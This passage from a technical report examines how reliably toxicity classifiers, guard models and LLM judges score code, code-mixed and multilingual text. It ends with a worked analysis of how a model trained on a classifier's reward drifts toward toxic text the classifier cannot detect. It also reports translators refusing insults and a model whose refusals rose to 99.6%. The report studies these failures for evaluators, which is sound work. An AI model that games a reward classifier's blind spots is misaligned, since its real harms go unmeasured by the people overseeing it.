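        return "Type a number, you idiot"
    return int(text)
```

This function shows an insulting message to anyone who types a letter by mistake. The message would probably get a high score as a website comment. Here it is surrounded mostly by brackets and programming words, and the classifier had few or no labelled examples of insults in code, so the score could stay high or drop. No scores have been published for either example.

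Names in code can't contain spaces, so programmers write `is_crap` or `isCrap`. The tokeniser in Detoxify's original classifier separates words at the underscore, which leaves "crap" intact. But it turns `isCrap` into "iscrap" and then looks for known pieces from the left, so "crap" may be split. Structured data can contain harmless values that look violent, such as `"dead": true` in a video game's saved data, and the tags on a web page use up tokens without adding meaning.

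Even a human rater would find some code hard to judge. If a user asks a chatbot for a program that blocks offensive words, the program has to list those words. Detoxify would probably flag the list, although most people would consider the answer harmless.

### What developers' conversations show

The closest measurements come from studies of how programmers talk to each other. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020), in *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, tested five toxicity detectors on 6,533 code review comments from Android, Chromium OS and LibreOffice, and 4,140 chat messages from the cryptocurrency project Ethereum. In a code review, one programmer comments on another's proposed changes. Two of the researchers labelled every text.

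One of the tools was a BERT model trained on Jigsaw's competition data. It closely resembles Detoxify's original classifier, with the same type of encoder and an AUC of 0.985 on Jigsaw's comments, against Detoxify's 0.986. The table shows results for this model and Perspective at a threshold of 0.5. The false positive rates are calculated from the study's other figures.

| Classifier | Texts | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
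|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Jigsaw comments | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 15% |
| Perspective | Code reviews | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 29% |
| Perspective | Developer chat | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 18% |
| BERT, Jigsaw data | Jigsaw comments | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 5% |
| BERT, Jigsaw data | Code reviews | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 3% |
| BERT, Jigsaw data | Developer chat | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 3% |
| BERT, retrained | Code reviews | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 5% |
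| BERT, retrained | Developer chat | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 9% |

Both classifiers did worse on code reviews than on Jigsaw's comments. Perspective flagged many non-toxic reviews as toxic, while the BERT model missed three quarters of the toxic ones. If Detoxify behaves like the related BERT model, it will understate toxicity in this kind of text more often than it overstates it.

The researchers list harmless uses of "kill", "execute", "dead", "garbage", "dirty", "naked" and "dump" that most of the tools wrongly flagged as toxic. One reviewer wrote "Remove the old, dead code", and another suggested killing some unneeded lines. Some tools also flagged unfamiliar abbreviations in capitals, such as DCHECK, a check that programmers insert in code. "Maybe a stupid question" was another common false alarm, because developers often use such words about themselves.

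Deleting these words before scoring would remove some false alarms but also hide real insults, such as a reviewer calling a colleague's change garbage. STRUDEL, an earlier tool made for developers' conversations, replaced technical words with neutral ones for part of its analysis. It still produced more false alarms than Perspective on the code reviews, with a precision of 0.35.

Some of the missed toxicity may come from a difference in definitions. The researchers counted flirting, sexual references, abbreviated swearing and insults to a person's work as toxic. The classifiers' training labels came from raters who answered Jigsaw's broader question about whether a comment was rude and likely to make people leave a discussion. Plain swearing is a less likely cause, because most of the tools caught it reliably.

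The figures also depend on how the reviews were sampled. Because toxic reviews are rare, the researchers took every review that Perspective scored above 0.5, then added equal numbers from five lower score bands. Toxic reviews made up 20% of this sample, but would have made up less than 1% of a random one. Perspective's false positive rate of 29% therefore applies only to this sample. It had flagged 0.24% of all 1.34 million reviews.

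Retraining on developers' own texts doubled the BERT model's F1 on code reviews. Almost all the gain came from finding more toxic comments, and the false positive rate rose slightly. Another Jigsaw-trained model's F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.88. The researchers tested each model on comments it hadn't seen, but these came from the same projects as the training data and the same two people labeled both, so some of the gain may reflect those people's standards.

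### ToxiCR and later tools

Most of the same team then built ToxiCR, a classifier for code reviews, described in *Automated Identification of Toxic Code Reviews Using ToxiCR* (Sarker, Turzo and colleagues, 2022). They added reviews from OpenStack, a cloud-computing project, bringing the total to 19,651 labelled comments. On these, Perspective had an F1 of 0.55 and ToxiCR had an F1 of 0.889.

ToxiCR can split joined names, so that `isCrap` becomes "is Crap", and it can delete 90 programming keywords such as "while" and "catch". These steps added little. A BERT model without any of the optional steps had an F1 of 0.887. Most of its performance seems to come from the labelled code-review examples. Reviews are mainly prose, though, so splitting names might help more with whole programs.

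*The Landscape of Toxicity* (2025) used ToxiCR on 101.5 million GitHub comments and flagged about 756,000 of them, or 0.74%. Two people read 600 of the flagged comments and judged 532 to be toxic, a precision of about 89%. On a separate labelled dataset, ToxiCR's recall was 87%. If both figures hold for all the comments, the true rate is about 0.75%, because the number of false positives is close to the number of toxic comments missed. The recall figure is less reliable here than the precision figure because it was measured on different text.

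A newer tool, ToxiShield, is a browser extension that detects toxic code reviews and suggests politer wording. *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 97% for ToxiShield's BERT classifier on 38,761 texts. That is higher than ToxiCR's F1, but the two scores come from different datasets and aren't directly comparable. Identifying the kind of toxicity was much harder, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model from 2024, had an F1 of only 42%.

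### Code that a model writes

A toxicity classifier's error rates on code reviews may not apply to programs written by a chatbot. A code review is a message from one person to another, usually in ordinary sentences with an occasional fragment of code. A chatbot's program is mostly code, and a rude word in it often isn't aimed at anyone in particular.

In *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of research from 2020 to 2024, Zhuo, Yang and Peng raise the possibility that models will write toxic code, which they infer from the toxic prose that Gehman and colleagues measured. The software datasets they describe come from developers' conversations, and nearly all are in English. None of the studies above tests Detoxify on code written by a language model, and there may be no such study. Without one, Detoxify's false-positive and false-negative rates on a coding assistant's output are unknown,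 and any toxicity it misses would matter more if a developer also used its score as a training reward.

Sarker and his co-authors recommended removing code from developers' messages before scoring them, because the code had caused several errors. That makes sense for conversations, but with a coding assistant the code is the output being tested. An evaluator could extract the parts written for people, such as comments and error messages, and score them separately. In the `read_age` example, the classifier would then receive "Type a number, you idiot" as an ordinary sentence. Names such as `isCrap` would need a separate check. Reporting separate rates for prose and code would also show how much of a model's toxicity rate depends on the scores for code, which are less reliable.

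### Mixed languages and Hindi in Latin letters

Many people mix languages in a sentence, which linguists call code-switching, and many write Hindi in Latin letters. Romanised Hindi has no standard spelling, so the word for "no" can be "nahi", "nahin" or "nahee", and a tokeniser may split each version differently. Some romanised words are also spelled like English words, such as "main", which means "I".

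Detoxify's multilingual classifier was trained on no labelled Hindi examples in either script. In a mixed sentence, it may detect an insult in the English part but miss one in the Hindi part. Perspective missed a romanised Hindi insult that Ghosh and colleagues put in an English sentence, but a single example doesn't give an error rate.

Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, draws on Chinese languages, Malay and Tamil. In *Safe at the Margins* (2025), Lim, Khoo and colleagues trained a language model called SEA-Lion to respond more safely to toxic Singlish, and graded it with LionGuard, a classifier made for Singlish. They tested the model on 12,500 unsafe prompts based on posts from Singaporean forums.

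| SEA-Lion | Responses LionGuard called toxic | Responses counted as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.5% | 9.3% |
| After training | 8.7% | 99.6% |

The paper claims a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the toxicity rate in the table fell by 83%. The 99% figure seems to come from the refusals.

The last row is odd, because a refusal shouldn't normally be toxic. Only 0.4% of the responses weren't refusals, so at least 95% of the responses that LionGuard flagged must have counted as refusals too. Some of these refusals may have repeated offensive words from the prompt. This is plausible because GPT-4o wrote the training examples using a list of harmful Singlish terms. Alternatively, the refusal count may be too high, because it included any response that began with a phrase such as "I cannot", whatever came next. Reading a few dozen of the flagged refusals would show which explanation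 is right.

So even a classifier made for a particular language variety can produce doubtful results. Because the study didn't run Detoxify or Perspective on the same responses, it doesn't show how much better LionGuard is.

### Long texts

Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which is about 15 lines of code. An insulting error message on line 40 would not change a program's score. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's published documentation did not include this limit.

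Code quickly uses up Detoxify's limit of 512 tokens because the original classifier's tokeniser makes a separate token of every bracket, comma and full stop. The 28 characters of `os.kill(pid, signal.SIGKILL)` come to about 12 tokens, and at that rate the limit is about 1,200 characters. Unitary's project page doesn't cover how the library handles longer texts. The library probably cuts them off, which users can check by scoring a long text with and without its last paragraph. If the scores are identical, the paragraph probably had no effect.

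Truncating texts can also spoil training data. If raters objected to an insult at the end of a long comment and the classifier receives only the beginning, it learns that the harmless beginning is toxic. *Towards non-toxic landscapes* (2019) describes a classifier that processed at most 200 words of each Wikipedia comment. To avoid such mislabelled examples, the researchers removed toxic comments over 200 words, about 5% of the toxic examples, from the training set.

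An evaluator can avoid the limit by dividing a text into segments, scoring each one and combining the scores. Suppose a program has 20 segments, and one containing an insult scores 0.99 while the others each score 0.01. At a threshold of 0.5, the evaluator would miss the insult by averaging the scores, which gives 0.06, but catch it by taking the maximum.

However, taking the maximum adds false positives, just as sampling 25 continuations does for the toxicity probability. With independent errors and a false positive rate of f per segment, the rate for a text with n segments is

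- 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table shows the result when f is 2%, and how low f would have to be to keep the rate for whole texts at 2%.

| Segments | Harmless texts flagged when f = 2% | f needed to flag only 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.1% |
| 40 | 55% | 0.05% |

If one harmless model writes programs of 5 segments and another writes programs of 40, the second will look more than five times as toxic. A function called `kill_child` may appear in many segments of one program and none of another, so in practice false alarms will cluster in fewer programs than the table suggests. Evaluators should choose the threshold using the maximum scores of harmless texts of similar length, because a threshold that suits single comments will be too low.

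Short segments also lose context. In *ToxBuster* (2023), a classifier for video-game chat had an average F1 of 77% when it received up to 64 tokens at once and 82% with up to 512. Chat messages often depend on earlier ones, so the loss may be smaller for code, especially if the evaluator splits the code between functions rather than at a fixed length.

Another approach is to train a classifier to mark the offending words. *ToxiSpanSE* (2023) does this for code review comments, using the ToxiCR data. A reader checking a flagged program could then see whether the marked phrase is an insult or a routine call to `kill`.

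## Translation, multilingual classifiers and language-model judges compared

An evaluator can score a chatbot's Hindi or Thai answers with a multilingual classifier, or translate them into English and use an English classifier. Guard models and LLM judges (general language models prompted to grade a text) can also grade them. Word lists cover more languages than any of these methods, but they are crude.

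| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it tends to fail | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | The text | A match or no match | Insults without a listed word; harmless uses of listed words | Almost nothing |
| Native or multilingual classifier | The text | Scores from 0 to 1 | Languages and kinds of text missing from its training data | One pass through a small model |
| Translation, then English classifier | The text, then its translation | Scores from 0 to 1 | Softened insults; translators that refuse | Writing out a translation of every text |
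| Guard model | A prompt or response, and a policy | "Safe" or "unsafe", often with a category | Policies that don't cover rudeness | One pass through a model with roughly 0.6 to 12 billion parameters |
| LLM judge | The text and written instructions | A label or grade | Subtle harm; instructions that leave toxicity undefined | Similar to a guard model, or a fee per text |

The encoder in Detoxify's original classifier has about 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. A language-model judge with 8 billion parameters therefore needs roughly 70 times as much computation for each token it reads. Translation also adds computation, because the translation system has to generate a complete English text before the classifier can start.

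### Word lists

The broadest toxicity lists cover 200 languages. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith et al., 2022) used them to check whether Meta's translation model added insults that weren't in the original. Human translators had made most of the lists by translating an English one. A sentence counts as toxic if it contains a listed entry as a separate word, so "ass" doesn't match "assistant".

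This rule only works if a program can tell where words begin and end, so a list for 200 languages doesn't give usable results in all of them. The researchers translated about 473,000 English sentences into 164 languages and left out 27 others, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Thai, because their software couldn't separate the words reliably.

Native speakers checked the flagged sentences in several languages. All 1,827 flags in Spanish were correct, as were all but one of 898 in French. But 36% of 1,192 flags in Western Persian were wrong, and so were 29 of 49 in Simplified Chinese. These results also depend on the text, because the English sentences described demographic groups in ways that often led to offensive mistranslations. The lists flagged little in translations of ordinary formal sentences, and the checkers confirmed only five flags across all the languages they examined.

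The same study found few misses, at most 2.9% of the unflagged sentences in any language. However, it counted a miss only when the sentence contained another form of a listed word, such as a plural, so it didn't count insults that weren't on the list.

In *RTP-LX*, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues tested the word lists on toxic prompts in 28 languages. The lists flagged 24% of the prompts on average, from 10% in Japanese to 46% in Thai, and almost none of the harmless texts. Some unflagged prompts are not misses, because the researchers had chosen about half of the English originals for the toxic text that followed them. Still, a low rate of listed words is weak evidence that a model's output is harmless.

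### Translating before scoring

*Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) compared translation with direct scoring in 17 languages. The researchers, most of them at Meta, wanted to advise people who have no labelled data in the language they need to score. They tested 27 pipelines, built from five translation systems, eight small classifiers and one LLM judge, on ten existing human-labelled datasets.

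A pipeline could score the original text with a classifier trained on matching data, such as French social media posts for a test on French social media posts. It could also use a classifier trained on other data, which is the usual situation, or translate the text into English and score the translation. The comparison used AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The table gives the best AUC for each approach, along with the classifier that did best after translation.

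| Language | Trained on matching data | Trained on other data | Translated | Best classifier after translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.88 | – | 0.99 | Detoxify original |
| Turkish | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 | Detoxify original |
| Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 | Detoxify original |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 | Detoxify multilingual |
| Arabic | – | 0.92 | 0.89 | Detoxify original |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 | Detoxify original |
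| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 | Detoxify original |
| Ukrainian | – | 0.64 | 0.85 | Detoxify multilingual |
| German | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 | Detoxify multilingual |
| Portuguese | – | 0.69 | 0.79 | Detoxify original |
| Thai | – | 0.57 | 0.67 | TextDetox |
| Telugu | – | 0.43 | 0.49 | DistilBERT |
| Kannada | – | 0.42 | 0.45 | DistilBERT |
| Malayalam | – | 0.38 | 0.45 | DistilBERT |
| Hebrew | – | 0.44 | 0.44 | DistilBERT |
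| Hindi | – | 0.46 | 0.44 | DistilBERT |
| Tamil | – | 0.42 | 0.44 | DistilBERT |

Translation beat classifiers trained on other data in 13 of 16 languages. It beat classifiers trained on matching data in only 3 of 7 languages (Amharic, Turkish and German). In 5 of those 7 languages the difference was 0.02 or less, so the two approaches were practically equal. Only Russian had a clearly better native classifier.

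Detoxify's original classifier (toxic-bert on Hugging Face) gave the best result after translation in seven languages. Bell and colleagues also used it as the fixed English classifier in their experiments on translation quality, refusals and judges. Much of the study is therefore about how well Detoxify works on translated text.

For Spanish, French, Italian and Turkish, the classifier trained on matching data was Detoxify's multilingual model, which Unitary trained on translated comments. These four rows therefore compare translating the training data once with translating every text to be scored. The AUCs are almost the same, so using the multilingual classifier for these languages saves the work of translating each text.

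Detoxify's multilingual classifier did worse on unfamiliar text, even in a language it supports. Unitary reports an AUC of 0.910 on Portuguese comments from Jigsaw's competition, but the classifier reached only 0.69 on Brazilian tweets. The two datasets have different labels, so the unfamiliar text may not be the only cause of the drop. Translating the tweets with OpenAI's GPT-4o and scoring them with Detoxify's original classifier raised the AUC to 0.79.

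### Six languages with results below chance

In the six languages in the last rows of the table, even the best pipeline had an AUC below 0.5, which is what random scores would give. Translation won in four of these languages, but beating 0.38 with 0.45 doesn't help detect toxicity. Excluding them changes translation's record from 13 wins in 16 languages to 9 in 10. That is a stronger result, but it applies mainly to languages with plenty of text on the web.

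Sampling error might explain the result for Hebrew, which had only 500 texts, but it can't easily explain the other five, which had more than 5,000 each. All five come from one dataset of comments in Indian languages, so a fault in the data or its processing is a plausible cause. If someone had accidentally swapped the toxic and harmless labels, for example, an AUC of 0.56 would appear as 0.44, and the pipeline with the highest reported AUC would actually be the worst. Reading a few dozen texts with their labels would show whether the labels were swapped.

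Translation worked unexpectedly well for Amharic. The study found that translation generally helps more when a language has more text on the web and when the translations are better. Amharic has by far the least web text of the 17 languages, yet classification of its translated texts reached an AUC of 0.99. Something specific to the Amharic dataset may have made its toxic texts easy to recognise.

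The selection of winners was also biased towards translation, because the researchers could pick the best of many combinations of translator and classifier, while in several languages only one classifier was available for direct scoring. The maximum of many results tends to be higher even when no method is better. When they used the same DistilBERT classifier, trained on Jigsaw data, for both approaches, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages. That makes the general finding more credible, although they still chose the best translator for each language, which someone without labelled data can't do by testing.

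### Translators that refuse

Language models trained to be safe sometimes refuse to translate insults. In the study, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, refused far more often in Thai than in any other language. In the other languages, it refused at most a few per cent of the texts.

Even a small refusal rate can distort a toxicity rate, because the refused texts are likely to be the toxic ones. A refusal such as "I can't translate this" is polite English, so the classifier gives it a low score. In the earlier example of language A, 5% of the outputs were toxic and the observed rate was 5.9%. If a translator refused a quarter of the toxic texts, the true positive rate would fall from 80% to 60% and the observed rate to 4.9%. Dropping the refused texts would also bias the result, since only 3.8% of the remaining outputs would be toxic. An evaluator should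 count the refusals separately and send those texts to another translator.

Bell and colleagues trained the Llama model further on translation examples, which reduced refusals in every language. People checked a sample of the texts that an automatic detector had marked as refusals and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. However, only 40% of the Arabic texts the detector had marked were real refusals. Retraining also raised the AUC in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with more data, but reduced accuracy in some of the others.

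### One small judge

The same Llama model also served as the study's LLM judge. The researchers prompted it to answer "toxic" or "not toxic" without defining toxicity. It labelled either the original text or its own English translation, and they compared it with Detoxify's original classifier on the same translations. Because the judge gave no score, they measured accuracy, the share of texts labelled correctly.

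In languages with little data, the judge did better on translations than on original texts in six of seven cases. Detoxify applied to translations also beat the judge in six of seven cases. Bell and colleagues conclude that small classifiers outperform LLM judges in these languages.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The seven languages with the least web text are Amharic and the six whose AUCs were below 0.5. In those six, Detoxify did no better than chance at ranking toxic texts above harmless ones, so a higher accuracy must come from something else. A classifier that flags almost nothing has an accuracy close to the share of harmless texts, so a judge that flags more can look worse even if neither can tell toxic from harmless. If the labels in the Indian dataset are reversed, so is the order of which methods did better there.

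Results from one small 2024 judge don't show how well the much larger models of 2026 would do. It would be easy to repeat the test with a current model and a written definition of toxicity.

### Agreement beyond chance

de Wynter and colleagues, nearly all of them at Microsoft, tested ten language models as graders in May 2024. Their dataset has about 1,100 prompts in each language. Most come from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and professional translators adapted them to each culture rather than translating them literally. Native speakers also wrote or collected 50 to 100 prompts for most languages that contain no swearing but could lead to an answer that offends people there. One example is a question about the role of a monarch, which is a sensitive subject in Thailand.

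Three people rated each text from 1 to 5 for overall toxicity and from 1 to 3 for each of seven kinds of harm. The models rated the same texts. The researchers first counted how often each model's rating exactly matched the human majority's, and most models did acceptably by this measure.

Exact agreement can be high for the wrong reason when one rating is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

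- κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each rating. Suppose people call 90 of 100 texts toxic and a judge calls all 100 toxic. They agree on 90%, but pₑ is also 90%, so κ is 0. The study used a weighted version, in which confusing 1 with 3 counts as a larger error than confusing 1 with 2.

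The human raters' average κ with each other was 0.62. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the models, had a κ of about 0.40 with the human majority, and Google's small Gemma 2B had about 0.08. Meta's original Llama Guard had the highest exact agreement of the ten models but the second-lowest κ. It produced almost no false positives and failed to detect toxicity or insults, which is consistent with nearly always answering "no harm".

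The models recognised violence, sexual content and insults fairly well, but were poor at recognising identity attacks, bias and microaggressions, such as asking someone "where are you really from?" They also agreed poorly with people on overall toxicity, the rating an evaluator would most want to use. Many tended to give scores at the ends of the scale, so they had trouble with texts that are harmful only in context. Agreement was up to about 10% lower in languages with less data.

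None of these models is current, and newer ones may agree with people more often. But if a paper reports only that its judge matched human labels on 90% of texts, readers still need to know how common each label was.

### Guard models by language

Guard models usually support more languages than Detoxify. Llama Guard supports eight, including Hindi and Thai, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), a study of safety classification in Polish. *PolyGuard* (2025) introduced guard models for 17 languages, trained on 1.91 million exchanges between users and chatbots. Much of that data is machine-translated, according to *PL-Guard*, so insults that exist only in the target languages are probably rare in it, as they are in Detoxify's training data.

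*OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports how well several guard models identified RTP-LX prompts as harmful. The table gives their F1 scores in per cent. The last column is the average over all the languages tested, including many not shown here.

| Guard model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Indonesian | Arabic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50.0 | 48.3 | 47.4 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 46.6 |
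| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 37.6 | 29.5 | 35.1 | 50.2 | 40.7 | 44.4 | 41.7 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 93.9 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 53.1 | 41.5 | 17.3 | 43.9 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 75.8 | 70.6 | 72.9 | 67.2 | 61.8 | 50.9 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B, strict) | 91.5 | 88.7 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 75.2 | 88.2 | 84.8 |

WildGuard did much better in English than in Arabic, as one would expect from a model trained mainly on English. Its F1 scores imply that it found almost 90% of the harmful prompts in English and about 9% in Arabic, assuming nearly all of its flags were correct. This assumption is likely to hold because most of the prompts are toxic.

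Llama Guard 3, by contrast, performs about equally badly in every language, probably because its safety categories cover risks such as crime and hatred rather than rudeness. A guard model can apply its policy correctly and still be a poor measure of toxicity. Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger but has a lower average score.

If 90% of the prompts are toxic, flagging every one gives an F1 of about 95%, so Qwen3Guard's high scores don't show that it avoids flagging harmless text.

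In another multilingual comparison, from *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), WildGuard scores 82.2 in English and 78.0 in Arabic. The gap is about 4 points here and 77 in the previous comparison, so it must depend heavily on the texts or their labels. A result from one benchmark is therefore a poor basis for choosing a guard model for a language. Both papers also introduce their own guard systems, so their developers have an interest in how the others score.

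Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, can mark a text as "controversial". Strict mode counts controversial texts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports that the 8B model averages 78.9 in strict mode and 87.1 in loose mode. That difference is about as large as the difference between the model's best and worst languages in loose mode. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calculates its averages using whichever mode did better on each benchmark. An evaluator has to choose a mode before seeing any labels, so their results will probably be somewhat lower.

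TextDetox's classifier is much smaller than these models. In the study by Bell and colleagues, it had an AUC of 0.92 on Arabic, higher than any translation pipeline, and 0.88 on both Spanish and Amharic. It also supports Ukrainian, but the study lists no Ukrainian result for it, perhaps because it was trained on the same dataset used for the test. Translation's large advantage in Ukrainian, 0.85 against 0.64, may therefore be smaller when a suitable classifier is available.

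### Checking a judge against people

Evaluators increasingly use a large hosted model in place of a classifier. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that change a model's parameters to stop it from giving harmful answers. Earlier work had used a classifier trained only on English, but this study covered nine languages, so it used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label each answer as safe or unsafe.

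Two native Chinese speakers who were fluent in English checked the labels and settled their disagreements by discussion. They agreed with Gemini on 95% to 98% of the answers. In English, before and after one of the edits, the results for 100 answers were:

| | Unsafe according to Gemini | Unsafe according to people | Agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 84 | 88 | 96% | 0.83 |
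| After the edit | 7 | 3 | 96% | 0.58 |

The last column is calculated from the other three. Agreement is the same in both rows, but after the edit, people considered only three of the seven answers Gemini flagged unsafe. As unsafe answers became rarer, false positives made up a larger share of the flags. The error is still too small to change the conclusion that the edit worked in English.

The check covered only English and Chinese answers from one model, so it provides no evidence about Gemini's accuracy in the other seven languages, which include Bengali, Hindi, Thai and Malay. A judge would be most useful in those languages because they have the fewest alternatives. The labels also concerned safety, which differs from toxicity because an answer can be dangerous without being rude.

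### Coverage against reproducibility

The methods with the best coverage are often the hardest to repeat. GPT-4o produced the best translations for 9 of the 17 languages in *Translate, then Detect*, but OpenAI can change or withdraw it, as Google can with Gemini. If researchers publish their translations, others can repeat the scoring, but they may be unable to translate a new model's outputs the same way later.

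Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor to Perspective:

| Requirement | What it asks of the people running the tool |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind each result, and give every version a citable name |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where that stops applying |
| Contextuality | Accept the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation as input |
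| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Test every language separately and publish the results |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and separate from vendors and from what it evaluates |
| Transparency | Open the weights, training data and annotation instructions to auditors |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity together with affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
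| Accountability | Have outsiders audit the tool, and publish what they find and what changed |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single withdrawal ends the service |

They argue that no available classifier meets both the reproducibility and validity requirements. Detoxify inherits the problems in Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the model name users call always points to the latest version, so the underlying model can change. Guard models can consider context and follow a written policy, but whoever writes the policy then decides what counts as toxic, and researchers rarely track versions of their prompts.

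The requirements would be hard to meet together. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that a tool that takes in information about the speaker, the target and the conversation has to handle more personal data, and they don't estimate what the whole project would cost. An evaluator testing a chatbot can supply context more easily, because they know who is speaking and already have the prompt. A guard model or judge that is given the prompt could distinguish an insult from a translation exercise that quotes one.

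Until a successor exists, they advise new projects to use open-weight models with clear version numbers and to publish the settings and system prompts of any LLM judge. They recommend human labels wherever possible. For Spanish or French, an evaluator could use a fixed copy of Detoxify's multilingual classifier and have people check a sample. For Kannada, where no pipeline in the Meta study did better than chance, an evaluator would need labels from Kannada speakers before trusting any automatic method.

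Someone who still prefers a hosted judge for its coverage can watch for changes by rescoring a control set of texts, as Pozzobon and colleagues recommended for Perspective.

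## Training a model to lower its toxicity score

The classifiers and judges compared so far only measure what a model writes. When a developer uses a toxicity score as a training reward, the classifier's errors also affect what the model learns.

### The training loop

The developer starts with a trained language model and keeps an unchanged copy of it. Training then repeats these steps many thousands of times:

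1. The model writes a response to a prompt.
2. The classifier scores the response.
3. A script converts the score into a reward, usually 1 − score, so a response that scores 0.9 earns 0.1.
4. The script subtracts a penalty if the model now gives the response a higher probability than the unchanged copy does.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with higher rewards become more likely.

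Without the penalty, a model could earn almost the full reward by answering every prompt with the same bland sentence. Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives response y, π₀(y) for the copy's probability, and β for the weight of the penalty:

- penalised reward = 1 − score(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The average of the logarithm over the model's responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has moved from the copy. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model.

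Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained GPT-2 this way with Perspective as the classifier. They also tried giving a reward after every sentence, equal to the drop in Perspective's score when that sentence was added. A sentence that raised the score from 0.1 to 0.7 received a reward of −0.6. The model learned faster because each reward was tied to the sentence that changed the score. But over a whole response, these rewards sum to the single reward plus a constant, so they still miss any toxicity that Perspective misses.

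*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used the same Perspective reward as a baseline for its method, in which GPT-3.5 also marks the toxic words in each response.

Other developers have used classifiers they can run themselves. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained a BERT classifier on Civil Comments. Like Detoxify's unbiased classifier, it also learned to predict which identities a comment mentions. For the toxicity labels, they kept only comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic and comments that no rater had called toxic. They left out the comments in between, about 22% of the data, so the classifier learned nothing about toxicity from them. Hugging Face's tutorial *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* uses a RoBERTa model trained to detect hate speech.

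| Set-up | Model | Reward | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2 large | 1 − Perspective score | Highest of 4 scores, averaged over prompts | 0.192 | 0.130 |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 large | 1 − Perspective score | Highest of 25 scores, averaged over prompts | 0.527 | 0.218 |
| Faal and colleagues | GPT-2 small | BERT toxicity output | Highest of 20 scores, averaged over toxic prompts | 0.642 | 0.174 |
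| Hugging Face | GPT-Neo 2.7B | RoBERTa "neutral" output | Average score | 0.188 | 0.092 |

Each set-up lowered its own measure, but the rows can't be ranked against each other because the models are old and the measures differ. The effect was weakest for GPT-J, the largest model in the tutorial, whose average score fell from 0.170 to 0.151. With 400 texts and scores this variable, that difference could easily be due to chance.

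### Where the training leads

If one response has a higher penalised reward than another, the model can raise its average by giving that response more probability. At the optimum no such shift helps, so every response has the same penalised reward. Solving for π(y) gives

- π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(reward(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β).

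Suppose a model writes three kinds of text, and one of them is toxic text in a language that the classifier can't read. Such text often gets a low score because the classifier finds no sign of toxicity in it. With β = 0.1, the optimum is:

| Kind of text | Share before | Score | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean English | 55% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 13,360 | 94.8% |
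| Toxic English | 40% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.7 | 0.01% |
| Toxic, unread language | 5% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 8,103 | 5.2% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the share of flagged text falls from 40% to about 0.01%. Real toxicity falls from 45% to 5.2%, and nearly all of the remaining toxic text is of a kind the classifier misses. Training therefore reduces real toxicity, but by a much smaller factor than it reduces flagged text.

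Training the model has also changed the classifier's error rates, even though the classifier itself is the same. Its true positive rate fell from 89% (40 of every 45 toxic texts) before training to about 0.3% afterwards. Correcting the new toxicity rate with the old error rates would still give about 0.02%, so evaluators have to measure the error rates again on the trained model's outputs.

In this example the blind spot shelters toxicity without attracting the model. The unread text's share barely rises, and it becomes rarer relative to clean English, because its score is slightly higher. The ratio between the two changes by a factor of

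- exp((clean score − unread score) / β)

With scores of 0.05 and 0.10, the factor is 0.61. If the unread text scored 0.01 instead, the factor would be 1.49, and its share would rise to about 12%. A blind spot draws the model in only when toxic text there scores below clean text. A weaker penalty strengthens the effect in either direction:

| β | Toxic English after training | Unread text, if it scores 0.10 | Unread text, if it scores 0.01 |
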